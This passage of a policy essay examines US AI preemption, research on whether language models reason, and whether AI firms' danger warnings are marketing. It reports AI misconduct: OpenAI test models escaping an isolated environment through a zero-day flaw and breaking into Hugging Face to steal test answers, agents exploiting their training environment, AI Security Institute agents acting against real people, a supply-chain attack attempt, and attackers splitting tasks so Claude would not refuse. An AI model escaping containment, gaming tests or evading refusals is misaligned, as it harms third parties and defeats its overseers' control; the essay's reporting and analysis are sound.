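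The lack of settled rules also did harm during the two weeks. Kahn reported that companies, especially in Europe, had begun to doubt whether they could rely on American models for anything essential. These customers lost confidence because officials improvised, whereas opponents of frontier regulation often warn that regulation itself will drive customers away.

### "Too powerful to centralize"

By August 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and was arguing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a federal AI regulator. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to spread widely, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks called the regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait to renew their driver's licenses. He wrote that it would "create long queues" for testing and handicap the United States against China,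 which would not accept the same limits.

Sacks had already named an alliance of corporate and state power as the most likely bad outcome in his August 2025 post. At the time, he also reassured readers that AGI was overhyped. But his 2026 slogan depended on the models being very powerful, since control of a weak technology would not be a concern.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting firms below a revenue threshold. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed this more on the cost of computing than on regulation. Kahn, in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026), added that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist,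 but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so rules could affect entry quite differently. Kahn also noted that Beijing already had stricter rules than Washington on labeling AI-generated content.

Sacks's slogan also fits awkwardly with preemption. If frontier AI is too powerful to centralize, that might be a reason to let several governments supervise it. He could answer that he meant control over the models, and that one light federal rule leaves more companies free to build them. That answer is coherent, but it depends on the federal rule being light, and the "central source of approval" Trump wanted sounds more like the regulator Sacks was mocking.

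### The case for preemption in late 2026

Supporters of preemption now almost never cite doubts about AI capabilities in their public arguments. They rely mainly on three other arguments, each of which is in some tension with the claim that language models are overhyped.

Anyone who argues that state laws could make the United States lose the AI race with China has to assume that AI will be very important, since a country loses little by falling behind in a technology with little future. They don't have to assume that it will reach superintelligence. Sacks held in 2025 that AI would transform the economy without a takeoff, and on that view winning still matters a great deal. But a technology powerful enough to decide a contest between great powers is probably powerful enough to do serious damage, which strengthens the case for some safety rules.

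The patchwork argument doesn't depend on what the models can do, but it supports only a single national standard, not any particular level of strictness. It is also weaker for frontier rules than for AI laws in general. A company's costs grow with the number of state laws if each requires something different, but if the laws overlap, the company can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest. Much of California's and New York's frontier law overlaps, since both states require published safety frameworks and use a $500 million revenue threshold. The November 2025 order contains a separate complaint, that the most restrictive states end up setting policy for the whole country. This objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if every state copied California's law word for word.

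Fear of concentrated power, as Sacks now puts it, assumes strong models outright.

Doubts about language models may still influence these arguments. A politician who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see little benefit in California's law, so even a modest compliance cost will be reason enough to want it gone. That politician doesn't need to mention language models in public. The charge of regulatory capture often relies on the same assumption, since it suggests that companies have exaggerated the danger. These private judgments could matter a good deal, but speeches and bills do not reveal them.

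Federal bills have moved away from strong preemption. Even the original FRONTIER Act would have blocked only a few kinds of new state duties on developers, while preserving protections for minors, rules for people who use or deploy models, and general laws that also apply to AI. Trahan's revision and the other two serious frontier bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place.

If F is the strictness of the federal rule and S that of a state's, the successive proposals would leave a developer in that state facing roughly these duties:

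- under the 2025 moratorium, neither F nor S, because Congress would have suspended state law without replacing it;
- under a federal ceiling, F;
- under a federal floor, the larger of F and S.

Real laws cannot be ranked on a single scale. If one state required more frequent audits and another required faster incident reports, somebody would have to decide which law was "more protective". Broadband Breakfast listed that issue among the questions for a December panel on preemption.

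A federal floor also leaves the industry with much of the patchwork of state laws it wanted to remove. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group was still asking for a single set of rules in late November, after technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, wanted legislation that "addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". With Democrats about to take over Congress, Londono looked to Trump's veto to keep any new law light.

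## Whether language models can reason: the studies cited and the later record

The full argument against frontier regulation starts from the premise that language models lack general reasoning and will not gain it. In August 2024, opponents of SB 1047 cited two studies to support a similar claim, and researchers at Apple published a third in June 2025. All three tested much weaker models than those of late 2026, so it matters whether the researchers found a lasting limit or only described the models of their day.

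"Reasoning" has no agreed definition. Some people mean a kind of performance, such as solving unfamiliar problems that take many steps, each depending on earlier ones. Others mean a particular process inside the system, or learning and understanding as people do. Nearly all the evidence is about performance.

### Abilities that come from the prompt

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extending the trend from smaller models. This worried some safety researchers, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning.

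*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) offered a less alarming explanation for many of the reported abilities, suggesting that they came from in-context learning. If a tester shows a model two solved puzzles and asks it to solve a third, a correct answer may only mean that the model can continue a pattern. A larger model may do this better without having gained any new skill at puzzles. To separate the two explanations, a tester can leave out the examples, use models with no training in following instructions, and see which abilities remain.

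The first version of the study, posted in September 2023, covered 22 tasks and 18 models with 60 million to 175 billion weights. After more than 1,000 experiments, Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities came from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study, gave the example of models answering questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign that the models knew about social life, but he attributed it to the models' growing ability to follow instructions.

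Even if this explanation of where an ability comes from is right, a model that can do an unfamiliar task once somebody describes it can still do the task. People who use a model, including criminals, normally describe what they want.

The study also tested whether reasoning emerges without specific training as models get larger. Since 2024, developers have deliberately trained models to reason. An experiment that finds no reasoning in older models without such training provides little evidence of how well models can reason with it.

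### The two press releases

The study's abstract ends with the advice that people should not overestimate what the models can do, and it contains nothing about control, safety or human survival. The University of Bath (2024), where Tayyar Madabushi works, went much further in its press release. The claim that eight organizations quoted to Newsom, that the models pose no existential threat, comes from the release's first sentence. The university added that the models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and are highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills.

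The unstated assumption seems to be that a system which needs explicit instructions will not do anything dangerous by itself. This does not address misuse, which the University of Bath acknowledged was still possible, and it applies poorly to agents, as the Hugging Face hack showed.

Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt led the research, and her university described it more carefully than Bath did. The headline of TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024) called independent, complex thinking "not (yet) possible", and the text reported no evidence that such thinking was developing. Bath had written that the models had "no potential" to master new skills without explicit instruction. Both universities quoted Gurevych's caveat that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", but Bath put it in the last paragraph.

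Gurevych's caveat was not an endorsement of frontier rules. She added that the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking linked to specific threats, and that people can control the models' learning process very well. She wanted future research to focus on other risks, such as fake news. Tayyar Madabushi told the University of Bath that regulating because of perceived existential threats would be "premature". The eight organizations therefore represented his policy view fairly, but they presented it as a finding of the experiments.

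The forecast about complex reasoning became outdated fastest. The universities announced the study on August 12, 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, a month later.

### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Lofgren and Eshoo relied on a different paper in their letter against SB 1047. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that a sudden jump in ability can come from the way researchers score a test.

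Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and the scorer gives one point if all ten are right and nothing otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its chance of scoring the point is

p^10.

A more forgiving scorer could count the wrong tokens, which would average 10 × (1 − p). The two scorers would see the same models quite differently:

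| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As the chance of getting each part of an answer right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the all-or-nothing score rises more than fivefold, while the average number of mistakes falls only from 2 to 0.5. Someone who tested one model at 0.50 and the next at 0.95 would think the ability had appeared suddenly. The researchers admitted that real errors are not independent, but the formula roughly reproduced the published jumps.

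"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability could result from how answers are scored. It used four sizes of GPT-3, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. As model size increased, performance jumped when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With enough test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The paper also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. By choosing a strict enough rule, the researchers could also make image-processing networks seem to gain an ability suddenly.

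None of this implies a limit to progress, because p can still approach 1 in the formula, and as it does, the all-or-nothing score approaches 1 too. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, "With bigger models, you get better performance." In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues also warned against concluding that language models cannot have emergent abilities. If progress is smooth, lawmakers may get more warning before a dangerous ability appears, which weakens the case for rules meant to guard against surprises, but smooth progress is no reason to think that the ability will never appear.

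The strict rule can also be the one that matters in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run. A smooth fall in errors can therefore produce an abrupt rise in the number of working programs. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score shows about real mastery of a task.

Later researchers have also found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at intermediate stages of training. Performance improved abruptly once the average prediction error in training fell below a certain level, even when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes Schaeffer's reading of the original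 charts and finds that jumps remain in several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. The scoring explanation probably accounts for many of the reported jumps, but not all.

Lofgren and Eshoo were wrong to say that the "mirage" paper had debunked a report of "sparks of artificial general intelligence". The phrase comes from the title of a 2023 report in which Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or cite the Microsoft report. They criticized charts that compare models of different sizes, whereas the Microsoft researchers mainly argued that one model did well on a wide range of tasks. A reader might still distrust the Microsoft report for other reasons, such as its informal tests and vague idea of general intelligence.

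### Apple's puzzles

A more direct challenge to reasoning models came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, suspected that models did well on standard mathematics tests partly because similar problems were in their training data. They used four puzzles instead, because they could make each one harder without changing its rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.
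- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue checkers in a row have to swap places by sliding or jumping. With n of each color, this takes at least (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- **Blocks World:** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack each time.

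The team mainly compared reasoning models with the same or similar models that didn't write out long reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary model, V3. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

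Two further results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. And when the team put the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues thought the models might be reaching "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

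Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the collapse mostly on the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models got zero for not solving it. In Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

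The arithmetic for the ten-token answer also applies to the long lists of moves. A ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves, so at ten tokens per move it takes about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen calculated that a model that gets 99.99 percent of tokens right would have a less than 37 percent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. A person writing out the moves by hand would probably make a mistake too.

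Some of Apple's results survive this criticism. Most models failed before nine disks, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen, who credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, corrected an earlier claim about token limits and suggested that the models were stopping early rather than running out of tokens. His test was small, and the standard program for Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could have memorized it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution, while solving the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing. This difference is evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 depended heavily on familiar problems, much as LeCun argues.

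The evidence for a permanent barrier to reasoning was always weaker. A model's failure to carry out 1,000 steps without tools offers little reassurance about an agent that can write a program, run it and read the result.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a standard estimate of the number of primes up to n is off by not much more than √n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that AI had already proved a weaker version with most of the same consequences for number theory. His title is a joke about a well-known dismissal of language models as systems that merely repeat text.

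The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program called a kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that dozens of people had compiled the code, and that two separate tools had matched its final theorem to that statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Bugs in Lean's kernel had let through false proofs before, so the communities also used two checkers that come with mathematical proofs of their reliability.

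This result is hard to explain as imitation. A proof checker rejects fluent but mistaken arguments, so Lemley's complaint about AI that only sounds intelligent does not apply here. Claude also could not have memorized the answer, since nobody had published one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a different proof, but his 940-page manuscript was by his own account far from ready.

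The proof is also an enormous piece of software. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without error. If a model had to write that much text in one attempt, with even a tiny chance of error at each token, it would almost certainly fail. But a model that works with a proof checker can see which step failed and try again, so its mistakes do not have to accumulate. Compilers and tests give the same feedback on ordinary software, which is one reason agents can now work on a program for hours.

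*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other successes, computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main programming contest for university students. According to Aaronson, no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, although several without one had been.

Gary Marcus, who had argued after GPT-5 that scaling had "lost steam", called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputed others' interpretations of it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and he thought current AI could not have done it alone. He also pointed to Lean and Mathlib, the library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. He compared the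 proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but did not lead to much else.

The human contribution matters a great deal to claims about autonomy or AGI, but less to whether Claude can reason, because Alpöge did not have a proof to dictate. Mowshowitz reported that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean can reject bad steps and automate some routine ones, but somebody or something still has to find the argument. Human mathematicians also build on libraries of earlier results. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and answers questions about law.

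Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. He doubts that the methods will carry over to biology, business or robotics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, who expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Marcus and Yudkowsky agree about why the methods worked in mathematics, but not about how much else can be tested in this way. Software often can be, while an experiment with living cells may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. This is a good reason to expect uneven progress, with reasoning strongest where answers are easy to check.

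Another complaint is that people cannot understand the proof. A proof that nobody can follow teaches people little, but it can still be valid. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge had released no explanation in ordinary language. Alpöge first said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was nearer 60,000. The length was partly a choice, however. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed computer checks. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years working out the ideas for themselves.

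Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters were predicting 2035 only a week earlier. This should make people cautious about confident claims about what these systems will never do, including the 2024 prediction that they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills.

### What still fails

Four days after the proof appeared, Kelly and colleagues at Google published a test of 544 questions that most people can answer easily. The best models still make mistakes on it that look absurd. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

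The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try and could solve every family within four tries. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent. For the weakest models, the gap between what they could solve at least once and what they could solve every time was as large as 80 percentage points.

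Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent tries all correct only about 89 percent of the time. The questions are also unrepresentative. Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, and that would look shocking for a model to fail. The scores therefore don't measure the error rate for ordinary work, but they do show that a model that can help prove a famous theorem can still be unreliable at something a child can do.

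Unreliability is a better argument against trusting a model with important work than against worrying about its misuse. A hospital needs the right answer every time, but an attacker who can check whether an attempt worked may need only one success. A method that works 20 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 89 percent of the time.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in seven areas, ranging from reading text in images to tracking objects. This fits LeCun's view that systems trained mainly on text have a poor grasp of the physical world. But a model that misperceives an object does not necessarily reason badly about it.

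Trick questions in text no longer separate people from models as clearly as they once did. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. Its makers used to advertise that people beat every model they had tested, with Claude Fable just behind at 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed out that claim.

### What is left of the first premise

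If "reasoning" means solving new problems that take many dependent steps, language models can reason. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that they can reason under any definition based on performance, unless the definition also requires perfect consistency or success in every field, and few people would meet either requirement.

Saying that language models work by recombining patterns no longer implies that they are weak. Critics can still describe them this way, since neither a proof nor a test score shows what happens inside a model, and Lu and colleagues may be right about where many of the older models' abilities came from. But if recombining patterns can produce a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859, a lawmaker cannot infer from "it only matches patterns" that a model is incapable of some other difficult task.

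The later record also contains little evidence that language models learn as people do. LeCun's example of the teenage driver still holds, because a proof in number theory doesn't show that a language model could learn as quickly from as little experience. Researchers interested in how minds work have good reasons to keep studying that difference.

The record also does not settle whether language models are, or will become, AGI. Mathematics and programming are only part of human intellectual work, and the parts with the best automatic checks. Showing that a model meets any of the usual definitions of AGI would require evidence from well beyond these two fields.

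The first premise is therefore defensible only if it is read mainly as a denial that the models' reasoning is "general." Its defender can say that the models reason well in some fields, poorly in others and never quite as a person does. That reasonably describes the models of December 2026, but it is much weaker than the claim that they cannot reason, and it leaves open whether an attacker would need the abilities they lack.

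## The charge that warnings about dangerous models are marketing

Proof that a language model can reason does not show that any particular warning about it is true. Most of these warnings come from the companies that build the models, and often only those companies can test a model before its release. Critics accuse them of exaggerating the danger to make a product sound powerful or to obtain rules that hurt competitors. Two announcements by Anthropic, in November 2025 and April 2026, led critics to make this accusation publicly.

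### The espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that it had intervened in what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign run mostly by AI. It blamed a group it linked with "high confidence" to the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. As The Stack explained, the attackers split the work into small pieces so that Anthropic's model Claude would not refuse it, and connected the model to ordinary open-source hacking tools.

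Democratic Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun, then still at Meta, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

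Security researchers' more concrete complaint was that Anthropic published no traces of the attack, such as web domains and digital fingerprints of the files involved. Companies that report attacks usually publish these so that others can search their own networks. Anthropic also did not name the hacking tools, so outsiders could not confirm its account and defenders could do little with it. The Stack also noted that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had backed away from a claim about how well a model could find software flaws, after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a flaw and its fix.

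The general claim was still plausible. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a report, including the usual traces of the attacks, on a hacking group that it was highly confident used language models. Part of its evidence was that the group made nonsensical decisions, so the report showed that attackers were using the models but not that the models made them much more effective. Other researchers pointed out that attackers were already breaking into badly run networks with simple scripts.

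### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. It gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the program and set a price for further use, so it was still selling the model to some customers.

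The best-known critics agreed that the alarm was overblown but gave different reasons. NewsX quoted LeCun dismissing it as "BS from self-delusion" and reported that he thought smaller, cheaper models could probably do similar work. Newport, a computer scientist, argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the ability was not new. Anthropic had said that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 such flaws. Mythos scored 83.1 percent on one well-known test, compared with 66.6 percent for Opus 4.6, which Newport considered solid progress but not a "nightmarish leap".

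Marcus and Schneier were both skeptical of Anthropic's Claude Mythos announcement, but neither man's skepticism was an argument against regulation. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that "we were played". He thought the tests had been too easy, the model was only incrementally better, and open models could already do a fair amount of the same work. But he also took the demonstration as proof that "we need to get our regulatory and technical house in order". In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026), a security researcher, called the announcement "very much a PR play". He still had no doubt that AI would transform cyberattacks before people were ready, and thought those who were panicking were right about the problem.

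### The smaller models

The claim that smaller models could find the same flaws came mostly from one experiment by Stanislav Fort, who works at Aisle, a company with its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort described extracting the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and giving it to small models. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one of eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

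LeCun's post was a reply to Aisle, and Schneier also cited Aisle. Newport cited Aisle's experiment twice, attributing it once to Hugging Face and once to Fort, until a reader pointed out that the two were the same. These apparently independent confirmations came largely from a single test by a company that benefits if customers think the choice of model matters little.

The test also left out the work of searching for an unknown flaw, which means finding the right few lines among hundreds of thousands of files. After Fort published his results, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tried six models three times each. All six detected the real flaw every time, but only one correctly identified the repaired code as safe every time.

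False alarms matter a great deal when flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all 10 but also flags half of the sound functions will produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about one report in 500 is real. If it flags only 1 percent of the sound functions, about one report in 11 is real, and a human team can check all of the roughly 110 reports.

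Aisle later answered part of this criticism in *System Over Model*, which described a program that works through a whole codebase without hand-picked extracts. The program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with very small models, and also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. Aisle already knew about the first flaw, but the new ones are good evidence that cheap models can find previously unknown flaws.

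### Easy tests and a real advance

The essay *Against Credulous AI Hype* examined Anthropic's most widely repeated number, a 72 percent success rate at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Anthropic ran the test on a copy of Firefox's code without some of the browser's critical defenses. Nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had since repaired. When Anthropic removed those two, the rate of full success fell to 4.4 percent. Anthropic published these details itself, but many people repeated only the 72 percent.

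A June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separated finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means building an attack that works. The researchers combined about 15 tests of exploitation and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, which they considered a clear jump.

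They were less sure that Mythos was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of extra searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than those tools.

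### Tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body with no model to sell. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them by itself. Its main results in 2026 were as follows.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
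| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones takes 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. No model had completed it before Mythos. But the conditions were easy. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

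GPT-5.5's result matters for the marketing charge because a competitor built the model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the institute had concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

The AI Security Institute built the Zero Energy network partly to remove the weaknesses of its earlier test networks, which had contained a deliberate way in. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no planted route. The institute spent five months on it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the network "to hold for a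 lot longer".

These conditions still favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stressed that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error had given the model a head start. The twelve successes were also all on one network, which makes them weaker evidence than successes on twelve different networks would be. In September the testing company Irregular had tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the highest level.

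### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, while being tested on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards and cut the test environment off from the internet. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) recounts that the models used a zero-day flaw to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face probably held the solutions to the test, broke into its systems and took them from its production database.

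Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Hugging Face's staff had identified and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted them, so this network did have defenders, but they stopped the attack only after the models had got in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's later investigation, which found that an unreleased research model had been the main driver of the attack and that OpenAI's training might have accidentally rewarded some of the behavior behind it. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their own environment.

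This is hard to see as an advertisement. OpenAI had to admit that it could not contain its own models and that they had broken into another company. It also paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. The AI Security Institute disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own, in which agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through the software supply chain.

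### Which objections survived

The objection to the espionage report still holds. The later tests make such a campaign more plausible, but they do not confirm Anthropic's account of what happened in 2025. Murphy had good reason to ask for more evidence before relying on the report.

The objection about smaller models is partly right. Cheap models can find many flaws, and Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos probably did less to keep that ability from attackers than the headlines implied, though Mythos was clearly ahead at building attacks. But the objection was never very reassuring, because if a model that anyone can download finds serious flaws for a few cents, the danger is more widespread than Anthropic claimed. That is a reason to doubt, as Newsom did in his veto message, that a law covering only the largest models would be enough.

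The complaint that the tests were too easy was right in April but is much weaker now. The tests of late 2026 used a hardened network and real products, and the Hugging Face attack was real. But nobody has publicly shown that a model can regularly beat an alert security team at a well-defended company.

Newport's description of Mythos as incremental was reasonable, but small steps add up quickly at this speed. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year that is a factor of

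2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9,

and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 beat the trend.

### What a commercial motive shows

Anthropic had commercial motives. Kahn reported in August that its sales were running at $65 billion a year and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can take a frightening announcement as a sign that a company is ahead.

How much this should matter depends on whether the company would have issued the warning anyway. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. The reader also thinks the company would issue a warning 90 percent of the time if the model is dangerous, and 60 percent of the time if it is not, because warnings attract attention. After a warning, the probability of danger is

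(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39.

The warning has raised the estimate only from 30 to 39 percent. If the company would issue a warning whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. The marketing motive doesn't lower the estimate below 30 percent in either case, as it would have to for "this is marketing" to support "this is false".

A good outside test can do much more. If a dangerous model would pass it 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 5 percent of the time, a pass raises the estimate from 39 to about 92 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the institute's results should count for more than anything Anthropic or OpenAI writes about its own models.

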